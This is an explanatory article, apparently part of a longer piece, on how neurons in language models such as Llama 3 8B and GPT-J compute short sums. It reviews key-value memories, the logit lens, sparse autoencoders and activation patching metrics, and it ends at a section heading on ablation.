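# How neurons in language models do arithmetic: key-value memories, pattern detectors and sparse circuits

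## How a language model answers a sum, and the question it raises

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Training adjusts its billions of numerical weights until its predictions fit a very large body of writing, and nobody programs arithmetic into it. Yet Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, continues the text "226 - 68 =" with "158" in one step, without written working. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer such behaviour from a network's weights and the numbers it computes. Short sums have become one of the field's standard cases, and much of the work on them studies how neurons, the smallest units of the network, produce the answer.

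Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which open models with 1 to 70 billion weights answer short integer problems immediately. These experiments do not cover the written steps that today's strongest models usually use to work through hard mathematics.

### From four tokens to a score for "158"

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, uses the prompt "226 - 68 =" as its running example. Much of the later work builds on or challenges this study. A model processes text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments, numbers and punctuation marks. Llama 3 splits this prompt into the four tokens "226", "-", "68" and "=". Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and the model starts by looking up the vectors for these four tokens.

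From there on, each of the four positions carries one running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer takes the current vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the update as

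$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $a$ and $m$ are the contributions of the layer's two parts, attention and an MLP. Llama 3 8B repeats the update 32 times. GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion weights, repeats it 28 times.

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head copies information from the residual stream at one position into the residual stream at another. In these models, a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions, so nothing about "68" reaches the position of "226". The subtraction can therefore happen only at the last two positions, which have access to both numbers. The model predicts the next token from the last position, the "=".

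The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) or feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. It expands the vector at that position into a much wider hidden layer and then compresses it again. Each unit of the hidden layer is a neuron, and GPT-J has 16,384 of them per layer, about 459,000 in all. At each position, a neuron's activation is a number that depends on how well the residual stream matches the neuron's input weights (its key vector). The neuron adds its output weights (its value vector) to the stream in proportion to that activation. For example, Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in the first MLP layer of Llama 3 8B that activates on numbers ending in 8. In the running example, it would activate at "68" but not at "226".

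After the last layer, the model compares the final vector at the "=" position with an output vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each token, its logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

$$z_t = u_t \cdot h_{\text{final}}, \qquad P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the logit of "158" is 3 higher than that of "168", then "158" is about 20 times as probable. Because the final vector is a sum, the logit of "158" is also a sum, to which every attention head and every neuron at the last position contributes, if we ignore a rescaling step just before the output. Most neuron-level work on arithmetic depends on splitting the logit into these contributions. For example, a neuron that adds the same amount to the logit of every number from 150 to 180 doesn't help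 separate 158 from 168, but it raises both relative to 258.

This general architecture leaves open which parts of the model a sum uses. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, were the first to trace how the information moves. In GPT-J, early layers process the numbers and the operator at their own positions, attention in the middle layers carries that information to the last position, and MLP layers around layer 20 add information about the result. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found that the transfer to the last position ends surprisingly sharply when Llama 3 8B adds three-digit numbers. Yan replaced the residual stream at that position with the one from a different sum. The model never gave the other sum's answer when the swap was made at layer 16 or earlier, and always did when it was made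 at layer 17 or later. Switching off all attention from layer 18 onwards left at least 99.9% of the answers correct. So a little past the model's halfway point, all the information needed for the answer is at the "=", and the MLP layers at that position do the remaining computation.

### Numbers that fit in one token

This simple account assumes that "226", "68" and "158" are each a single token, which is not true in many models. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models split every number into single digits, whereas newer Llama models and OpenAI's open GPT models have a separate token for each number of up to three digits.

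This makes a large difference to anyone tracing the computation. If the answer is one token, the model has to compute all of it in one pass, at one position, and a single logit measures how well it did. If the answer comes out digit by digit, the work spreads over several passes, and part of it may not have started when the first digit appears. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) compares the two cases directly. Gemma and Mistral are model families with single-digit tokens. While they were producing the first digit of a three-digit sum, a simple classifier trained on their internal vectors could recover that digit reliably, but it could recover the units digit less than 24% of the time. In Llama 3, it could recover all three digits with high accuracy.

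Even Llama splits longer numbers into several tokens. Its tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, as *IGC* (2025) describes for Llama 3.1 8B, so "12345" becomes "123" and "45", and the token "123" stands for 12,300 rather than 123. Most studies use numbers small enough to fit in one token. Nikankin and colleagues put the limit at 1,000 for Llama 3 and at 520 for GPT-J and Pythia, a family of open research models. The exact limit depends on the format of the prompt. Kantamneni and Tegmark give 361 for GPT-J, counting numbers with a space in front, and 557 for Pythia-6.9B.

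Nikankin and colleagues analysed four models. They used operands from 0 to 300, took division to mean integer division, and left out every problem whose answer was negative or too large for one token. The models differ a great deal in how well they do on these problems:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
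| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The two older models' division scores overstate their ability, since half of the permitted division problems have the answer 0. Their subtraction scores matter more, because the search for the responsible components uses only problems that the model answers correctly. An account of subtraction in Pythia-6.9B therefore explains only the 4% of problems that it gets right. Scores also vary with the operands and the prompt. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured 80.5% on addition for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia-6.9B, using operands below 100 and a more explicit instruction in the prompt.

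Other groups have tested more models, mostly relatives of those already listed. Stolfo and colleagues also tested Pythia 2.8B and the original LLaMA 7B. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested smaller Llama 3.2 models, with 3 billion and 1 billion weights. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) included OLMo 2 7B, and Gemma 2 9B as an example of a model with single-digit tokens. Nearly all of this work includes Llama 3 8B, so much of what follows describes that model and its close relatives.

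### A table, a procedure or a collection of partial rules

Suppose that a model gives "158". There are at least three quite different ways in which it might have got there.

The model might have memorised a table of answers, with one entry that links 226, minus and 68 to 158, and a separate entry for 227 - 68. Operands from 0 to 300 give 301 × 301 = 90,601 pairs for each operator, or 45,451 for subtraction if we leave out negative results. A network with billions of weights plausibly has room for that many entries. But a pure table would only cover pairs that appeared in the training text, and the model should be more accurate on problems that appeared more often. When an entry is missing, there is no particular reason for the wrong answer to resemble the right one, unless perhaps the model borrows from a neighbouring entry.

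Or the network might carry out a general algorithm, such as the column subtraction that children learn. In the units column, 6 is less than 8, so we borrow ten and write 16 - 8 = 8. The tens column now has 1 left, which is less than 6, so we borrow again and write 11 - 6 = 5. The hundreds column has 1 left. The same few steps work for every pair, including pairs that nobody has written down. Mistakes should then be systematic. For example, a fault in the borrowing step would make the answers wrong in problems that need a borrow, typically by exactly 10 or 100, without affecting other problems.

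The third way is a set of partial rules, or heuristics, each of which narrows the answer without fixing it. Take these three for 226 - 68:

- The result lies between 150 and 180.
- A first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 8 give a result ending in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178.
- The result leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, which leaves 158.

The selection is made up for illustration, but Nikankin and colleagues did look for ranges, digit patterns and remainders, among other types of rule, in neurons, and they found a neuron for the range from 150 to 180. In a network, such rules would add to logits instead of eliminating numbers, so the answer can still be right when one rule is weak or missing, as long as the others add enough. Partial rules do extend to unseen pairs, wherever enough of them apply. Their errors should be near misses. Without the third rule, 168 becomes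 a likely wrong answer because it has the right last digit and is in the right region. Damage to one rule should mostly reduce accuracy on the problems that the rule covers.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, considered much the same options for 36 + 59 in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Its researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the rough size of the sum along one path and its last digit along another, then combines the two, rather than using a big addition table or the school method. But when Claude is asked how it got 95, its answer is that it added the columns and carried the 1. Anthropic's explanation is that a model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written, and learns to do arithmetic separately. Whatever the reason, the model's own description is poor evidence about the mechanism, so finding the mechanism requires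 examining the network's internal computation.

Accuracy scores don't settle the question either. At 96% accuracy, Llama 3 8B misses roughly 1,800 of the 45,451 subtractions. Nikankin and colleagues reasonably contrast imperfect scores like this with the robustness of a genuine algorithm, but a perfectly general procedure would also make occasional mistakes if it ran on slightly noisy representations of numbers.

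The three options, memorisation, heuristics and an algorithm, also overlap. A rule that says "6 and 8 give 8" is itself a small memorised table. A complete set of rules, meanwhile, can solve every addition problem in range. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one with a given last digit, so it is enough to have an estimate that always places the sum within the right run of ten and a last-digit rule for every pair of digits. It would be odd not to call this an algorithm. Much of the disagreement in the field is therefore about how complete and orderly the parts are. Nikankin and colleagues place their models between memorisation and algorithm, with a "bag of heuristics". Baeumel and colleagues report separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, and take this as a sign of more structure than heuristics alone would have. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who study nearly the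 same models as Nikankin and colleagues, argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B run a general algorithm that adds numbers as angles on circles. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a similar module in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B.

### Why sums make a good test case

Most of what a language model does is hard to score. A summary can be good in many ways, and even the answer to a factual question may have several acceptable wordings. But a subtraction has one right answer, and if that answer is a single token, its logit measures how close the model came to giving it.

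Sums are also easier to vary precisely than, say, questions about history. A short program can write tens of thousands of them with the same length and layout, so that two prompts differ in exactly one respect. Stolfo and colleagues used this to separate information about the operands from information about the result. They compared pairs of problems such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, in which both numbers change but the answer stays at 32. A component that matters when the answer changes, but hardly matters when only the operands change, probably handles the result.

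The greatest practical advantage may be that a neuron's behaviour can be plotted on a grid. The first number is on the vertical axis, the second is on the horizontal axis, and the colour of each square shows the neuron's activation at the "=" position for that pair. A neuron that depends only on the first number produces horizontal stripes, and one that depends only on the second produces vertical stripes. The neuron for subtraction results between 150 and 180 produces a diagonal band, because the two numbers must rise together to keep the difference in that range. A neuron that responded to one memorised problem would produce a single dot.

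Such a picture is easy to over-interpret. A network could spread a memorised table over thousands of neurons without any one of them showing a clean dot. Stripes that repeat every ten squares fit a rule about last digits and a step in a general procedure equally well. The grid also shows only when a neuron is active, not whether the answer depends on it. To find that out, researchers have to change the activation, for instance by patching in its value from another prompt, and check whether the model still answers "158".

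## A neuron as a key and a value

With a little algebra, we can calculate a neuron's contribution to each logit from its activation and value vector. The neuron's function is a separate, empirical question, and discussions of "memories" in language models often conflate the two.

### One neuron's share of one logit

Let $x$ be the vector that an MLP layer receives at one position, which is the residual stream after a rescaling step. GPT-J and Pythia use a plain MLP. Each neuron $i$ takes the dot product of $x$ with its key vector $k_i$ (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results). A fixed function $\sigma$ then leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into roughly zero. The result is the activation $c_i$, and the layer's output is

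$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i c_i v_i, \qquad c_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

where $v_i$ is the neuron's value vector. (The formula leaves out constant bias terms.) This is just matrix multiplication written out row by row, so it is exact for every input. Because the output goes straight into the residual stream, and the logit of token $t$ is a dot product with the output vector $u_t$, the neuron's direct contribution to that logit is

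$$c_i \, (u_t \cdot v_i)$$

if we again ignore the rescaling before the output. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, call $u_t \cdot v_i$ the static score, because it is the same for every prompt, and $c_i$ the dynamic coefficient.

Llama 3 works differently. Its MLP layers are gated, a design that Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), it has become standard in open models, including DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. A gated neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector $g_i$ and a linear input vector $w_i$, and its activation is a product of two readings:

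$$c_i = \text{Swish}(g_i \cdot x)\,(w_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The rest of the decomposition stays the same. Nikankin and colleagues treat the product as the activation of the neuron's key, so "key" is now shorthand for a pair of vectors.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the residual stream has two dimensions instead of several thousand, and that $x = (2, 1)$ at the "=" position. Take a gated neuron with $g = (1, 0)$, $w = (0.5, 1)$ and $v = (0.2, 0.1)$. The gate reading is 2, which Swish turns into 1.76. The other reading is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2, so the activation is 1.76 × 2 = 3.52. If the output vector of "158" is (1, 2), its static score is 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4, and the neuron adds 3.52 × 0.4 = 1.41 to the logit of "158". If the output vector of "258" is (-2, 1), its static score is -0.3, and the neuron changes that logit by -1.06.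 The neuron therefore raises the logit of "158" by 2.47 relative to that of "258", which multiplies the probability of "158" relative to "258" by about twelve.

Now suppose another prompt gives $x = (2, -2)$. The gate reading is still 2, but the other reading is 0.5 × 2 - 1 × 2 = -1, so the activation is -1.76. With the same weights, the neuron now subtracts 1.76 times its value vector, which lowers the logit of "158" by 0.70 and raises that of "258" by 0.53. A plain neuron can hardly do this, because $\sigma$ keeps its activation from falling far below zero.

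*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that a gate input slightly below zero also flips the sign of the activation, though only weakly (Swish of -1 is -0.27), and that reversing the signs of both $w_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the neuron's output unchanged. To tell whether a gated neuron promotes or suppresses a set of tokens, we therefore need both the direction of its value vector and the sign of its activation on the prompts in question.

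When the gate reading is large, Swish barely changes it, so the activation is close to a simple product. That product is a difference of two squares:

$$(g \cdot x)(w \cdot x) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[\big((g+w)\cdot x\big)^2 - \big((g-w)\cdot x\big)^2\right]$$

When the gate is open, the activation is strongly positive if $x$ lies along $g + w$ and strongly negative if it lies along $g - w$. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore counts each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign. A neuron could in principle respond to two unrelated patterns, with opposite effects on the logits.

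### What the keys and values contain

The key-value reading of MLP layers in language models goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). Others had already noticed that an MLP resembles a "neural memory", which compares its input with stored keys and returns a mixture of the matching values. Geva and colleagues added the question of what a trained model's keys and values contain.

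The model was small by current standards, with 16 layers and 247 million weights, and was trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each layer has 4,096 neurons. The researchers drew ten at random from each layer, 160 in all, and computed their activations on every prefix of every sentence in the training text (for "I love dogs", the prefixes are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs"). For each neuron, they kept the 25 prefixes that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25, and marked each pattern as shallow (such as a repeated word) or semantic (such as a topic).

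They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the texts fitted some pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to texts ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 up, semantic patterns were more common, such as texts about television shows or texts that stop partway through a time range.

This is good evidence that strong activations are not arbitrary, but the test was lenient. A pattern had to appear in only three of 25 texts to count, only one person judged each neuron, and the study did not test random directions in place of the keys. The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron also suggests that many neurons respond to several things.

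The researchers tested the values more strictly. They multiplied each value vector by the output matrix to find the token with the highest static score, then checked whether that token came next in the neuron's top trigger text. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 on, the rate rose to as much as 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. So keys and values in the upper layers are linked, but for at least 96% of neurons the top-scoring token was not the next one in the top trigger text. For some neurons the link was very clear. One neuron in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and "part" came next in 92% of its 50 strongest trigger texts, including one that ended "owing in large".

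A layer's prediction usually depended on many neurons rather than one. A typical text activated 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual neuron. Partial contributions from many neurons can add up to a token that none of them ranks first, and a collection of partial arithmetic rules would need to combine in the same way.

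A value vector may be better judged by whether it promotes a recognisable group of tokens than by whether it predicts one exact next word. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues tested for such groups in 2022. Annotators looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each of 160 value vectors from the same Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2, and noted any pattern that covered at least four of the 30. One GPT-2 vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another promoted "kg", "percent", "yards" and "pounds". This time there was a control, a set of random vectors with similar statistics. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the value vectors' top tokens belonged to some pattern, against 22.7% for the random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%.

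The researchers also picked ten GPT-2 value vectors that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at a high level. The share of toxic continuations on a set of provocative prompts fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model's general predictions got somewhat worse. At least for these vectors, the tokens with high static scores helped predict the effect on the output. By the same standard, a value vector that raises all the numbers from 150 to 180 promotes a concept.

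### Reading a vector with the logit lens

Both studies use the logit lens, which multiplies a vector from inside the model by the output matrix to see which tokens score highest. Applying it to a value vector gives the static scores, while applying it to the residual stream after layer 20 gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that this amounts to assuming that all later layers add nothing.

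For early layers the assumption often fails badly. Layers can represent the same information in different directions, and the output matrix fits only the last layer's format. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was also systematically biased toward some tokens. At most layers its average token probabilities diverged from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the top tokens in early layers come mostly from outside the thousand most frequent ones. Most of the vocabulary also lies outside that thousand, so the readings may be little better than noise. Belrose and colleagues addressed the mismatch with the tuned lens, which adds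 a small trained translation step for each layer before the output matrix.

Given these failures, the near-zero agreement in layers 1 to 10 could mean either that lower-layer values have nothing to do with their trigger texts or that the output matrix doesn't decode those values correctly. Geva, Schuster and colleagues suggest the second explanation themselves.

Even a good dictionary for translating value vectors into tokens can't explain every neuron, because some values encode features for later layers instead of possible answers. Nikankin and colleagues found that this is often true of arithmetic neurons whose activation depends on only one operand. Such a neuron might contribute the feature "the first number is above 200". Its value would look like a jumble of tokens through the lens, and it might add nothing directly to the logit of "158", yet a later neuron could depend on it. The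 lens can also make a token seem more important to the output than it is, since, as *PatchLens* (2026) notes, later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

The lens is more reliable for neurons that promote the answer directly. Most arithmetic neurons of interest in Llama 3 8B are in the second half of the network. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) studies layers 18 and 22 of Llama 3.1 8B because the residual stream matches the output matrix best in the middle-to-late layers. But what the lens shows is still a correlation, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses, so it needs to be checked by intervention, just as an activation grid does.

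### Three meanings of "memory"

The word "memory" can mean three things here, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

The term "key-value memory" can refer to the algebra alone. Any MLP with one hidden layer, even one with random weights, computes a sum of value vectors weighted by activations. In this sense every such MLP is a key-value memory, so the term doesn't help predict how a particular one behaves.

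It can also mean that training has paired patterns with suitable responses. This claim would be false if a key responded to nothing that anyone can describe, or if its value promoted tokens unrelated to the pattern. The two studies by Geva's group support the claim for a fair number of neurons, and the work on arithmetic depends only on this claim. For example, a neuron that activates when a subtraction's result lies between 150 and 180, and then promotes those numbers, pairs a pattern with a response without containing the entry "226 - 68 = 158".

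The strongest reading is that particular neurons store particular facts. Dai and colleagues, who introduced the term "knowledge neuron" in 2022, argued that two to five neurons are enough to locate a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa". When they set those neurons to zero, the right answer became less probable and the probabilities of other tokens hardly changed. Meng and colleagues developed a related method, ROME, which rewrites a fact by editing MLP weights.

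Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, tested both methods and concluded that the thesis is at best an oversimplification. The search for knowledge neurons worked just as well on grammar. In BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, it found one neuron for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also affected "scattered", which merely tends to occur with plurals. The effects were also too small to change many outcomes, and suppressing the grammar neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices. For facts, earlier tests of the same editing method had found success rates between 1.66% and 47.86%.

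ROME did much better on the exact sentence it edited, with success rates above 96%, but the change didn't carry over to equivalent sentences. After an edit changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still treated Ottawa as the capital when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

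A defender has several replies. One kind of memory could hold both grammar and facts, so finding grammar neurons with the same search doesn't show that facts are stored elsewhere. We should expect small effects if a fact has backup copies across many neurons. And a key-value memory only works in one direction, so a key that responds to "the capital of Canada" need not respond to "Ottawa is the capital of". This asymmetry is a reason not to call the content "knowledge", but it is little evidence against storage. There is also some positive evidence from Hong and colleagues (2025), whom Avrahamy and colleagues cite. In Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, ablating neurons that strongly promote a single concept made the models worse at producing facts about that concept.

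These replies support a modest version of the thesis, that MLP neurons help to retrieve facts, but not the stronger claim that a few neurons store a fact in a form the model can use in any wording. The editing results are strong evidence against that stronger claim. In arithmetic, the equivalent of a stored fact would be an entry in a memorised table, and the key-value formula alone gives no reason to expect one.

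### Neurons compared with learned features

An older doubt about reading neurons individually is that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Many researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Its training objective favors accurate reconstruction with few features active at a time. A transcoder is similar but learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, also through a hidden layer in which few units are active.

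In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested whether the second network is worth the trouble by running SAEBench, a set of tests designed for sparse autoencoders, on the neurons of five language models. The table gives some of the results for layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. One set of neuron scores uses all activations, and the other uses only the ten largest at each token.

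| Test | Sparse autoencoder | All neurons | Ten largest only | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well a short description predicts when a feature is active | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| How well a few features detect a given concept | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| How far one simple concept splits into several features (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| How well features separate concepts that tend to occur together | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

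Neurons score almost as well as the autoencoder on the first two tests and better on the third. The autoencoder has a larger lead on the last test, although Ye and colleagues warn that this score is unstable. In the last column, an untrained network detects concepts nearly as well as a trained one, so a high score for detecting concepts is weak evidence of what a model has learned.

A small human evaluation on Gemma 2 2B gave a similar result. One of the researchers judged 50 features of each kind without knowing their origin, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons and 35 of the autoencoder features. Transcoder features did better, with 23 unclear, but more of the clear ones were superficial. So neurons can fairly be called "nearly as interpretable" as autoencoder features, although most of both showed no clear pattern.

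Ye and colleagues also found that 66% of the transcoder's features resembled no neuron, and only 3.2% matched one closely. A year later, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 transcoders and concluded that many features are "neurons in disguise". The two results are compatible because Ye and colleagues counted features at one middle layer and required a very close match, while Shabalin and Piotrowski used a looser criterion and also counted how often each feature is active. Features that match a neuron are a minority of the dictionary, but they are active more than ten times as often as the others. They are rare in early layers, but in late layers they account for over half of all feature activations.

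Learned features are still better than neurons at detecting very specific patterns. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. They also found that neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but clearly harder across the full range of activations. A label such as "results from 150 to 180" is usually based on the prompts that activate a neuron most, so it may be accurate for those prompts but miss what the neuron does when it is weakly active.

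## How patching and ablation measure a neuron's causal role

Two kinds of intervention can show whether an answer depends on a neuron, which activation grids and the logit lens can't do. In activation patching, researchers replace the neuron's activation with its value from a run on another prompt. In ablation, they set the activation to zero or to an average.

### Swapping one activation

For "226 - 68 =", the procedure that Nikankin and colleagues use has four steps:

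1. Run the model on a randomly chosen counterfactual prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and store all its activations. The answer to this prompt is 38.
2. Run the model on "226 - 68 =" and record the probabilities of "158" and "38".
3. Run it on "226 - 68 =" again, but overwrite one activation, say that of a single neuron at the "=" position, with the value stored in step 1. The later layers then work from the altered residual stream.
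4. Compare the probabilities of "158" and "38" with those from step 2.

Both prompts have four tokens, so each position in one has a counterpart in the other. The researchers repeat the last two steps for each component and average the effects over many prompts.

Patching can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two prompts. "21 + 17 =" changes both numbers and the operator, so it can reveal neurons that respond to any of the three. "226 + 68 =" changes only the operator, so it would test for that alone. A neuron that responds to arithmetic in general has about the same activation in both runs, so swapping it has little effect, even if the answer depends on it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) makes the same point with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that process the landmark,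 while patching from the same sentence in Italian finds those that respond to the language.

### Putting a number on the effect

Let $r$ be the original answer (158) and $r'$ the counterfactual one (38), and let $P$ and $P^*$ be the probabilities before and after the patch. Nikankin and colleagues take their effect score from Stolfo and colleagues:

$$E = \frac{G + L}{2}, \qquad G = \frac{P^*(r') - P(r')}{P(r')}, \qquad L = \frac{P(r) - P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}$$

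Here $G$ is the relative gain of the counterfactual answer, and $L$ compares the original answer's loss with what is left of it.

Suppose a patch lowers the probability of "158" from 0.80 to 0.40 and raises that of "38" from 0.0001 to 0.001. Then $G$ is 0.0009 / 0.0001 = 9, $L$ is 0.40 / 0.40 = 1, and $E$ is 5. The probability of the right answer, "158", fell by 40 percentage points and that of "38" rose by only 0.09, yet the rise accounts for nine tenths of the score. The table compares this patch with two other hypothetical patches that start from the same probabilities.

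| Patch | "158" after | "38" after | E | Fall in logit of "158" relative to "38" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.001 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.0001 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| C | 0.79 | 0.002 | 9.5 | 3.0 |

Patch B gets the lowest score even though it nearly wipes out the right answer, while Patch C gets the highest and hardly affects it. Counting "38" is useful because a rise in its probability suggests that the neuron carried specific information from the other prompt, whereas damage of any kind can lower the probability of "158". But a ratio with a tiny denominator can become extremely large, which also distorts averages. If E is 0.5 on 99 prompts and 500 on one, the mean is about 5.5.

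Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, ran into this problem when they repeated Stolfo and colleagues' experiment on GPT-J. The score peaked extremely sharply at certain MLP layers, and much of that peak came from the denominator. They patched in the opposite direction, from the original prompt into the counterfactual one, so the tiny probability was that of the original answer.

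Both guides recommend the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. Each component adds roughly the same amount to this difference however confident the model already is. But according to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point.

Probabilities can also hide components that work against the right answer. The standard test case is indirect object identification, in which the small model GPT-2 has to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Two attention heads are known to make the right name less likely. Zhang and Nanda patched activations into runs in which the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They found only one of the two heads when they measured probability,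 but both when they measured the logit difference.

The logit difference has weaknesses too. It improves even if a patch only lowers the wrong answer's logit, and it depends on which wrong answer we pick, as the table shows. Patch B scores poorly because the model was never likely to answer "38". A near miss such as "168" would better test how the model separates the right answer from plausible wrong ones.

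### Breaking an answer and restoring it

Nikankin and colleagues insert counterfactual ("corrupted") activations into a run on the original ("clean") prompt, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. In denoising, the model runs on the corrupted prompt, "21 + 17 =", and we insert an activation from the clean prompt, "226 - 68 =", to see whether the model outputs "158". Noising tests whether the clean activation is necessary to keep the answer, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer.

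Noising and denoising can give opposite results. Suppose one attention head copies 226 to the last position, another copies 68, and the answer needs both. Noising either head breaks the answer, so noising finds both. Denoising the first head alone does not restore the answer, because the second still supplies 17 from the corrupted prompt. Suppose instead that two neurons promote "158" and either is enough. Noising one of them leaves the answer intact, while denoising one restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these cases as AND and OR gates. Neither method is better in general, and using only one misses one kind of structure.

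Denoising also tends to favour late components. When Yan swapped in the whole residual stream from another sum at the "=" position, at layer 17 or later, the model always gave that other sum's answer. This shows that the vector is sufficient to produce the answer, but not which heads and neurons produced the vector, because their clean outputs are already in it.

### Direct and indirect effects

Patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, a statistical framework for studying how a cause produces its effect. The total effect of replacing "226 - 68 =" with "21 + 17 =" is the resulting change in the output. Patching one neuron measures the indirect effect via that neuron, which is the part of the change that passes through it. Naganna and colleagues therefore call E the indirect effect. The direct effect is the change that remains if we replace the prompt but hold the neuron at its original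 value.

A neuron's total effect on the output also has a direct part, which is the activation times the static score from the key-value formula, and an indirect part, which passes through later layers. If a neuron directly adds 1.4 to the logit of "158" and patching its activation to zero lowers that logit by 2.0, the other 0.6 comes from changes in later layers. A neuron in the last layer has only a direct effect, apart from the rescaling before the output. The effect of a neuron that only supplies features to later layers is mostly indirect.

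Path patching separates these routes. An ordinary patch changes the input of every later component, while a path patch changes only what one chosen component receives. If we feed neuron A's counterfactual output to neuron B while everything else still receives A's original output, any change in the answer must have gone through B. This distinguishes a neuron that passes on A's information from one that only amplifies or dampens a signal A also sends directly to the output.

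### Zero and mean ablation

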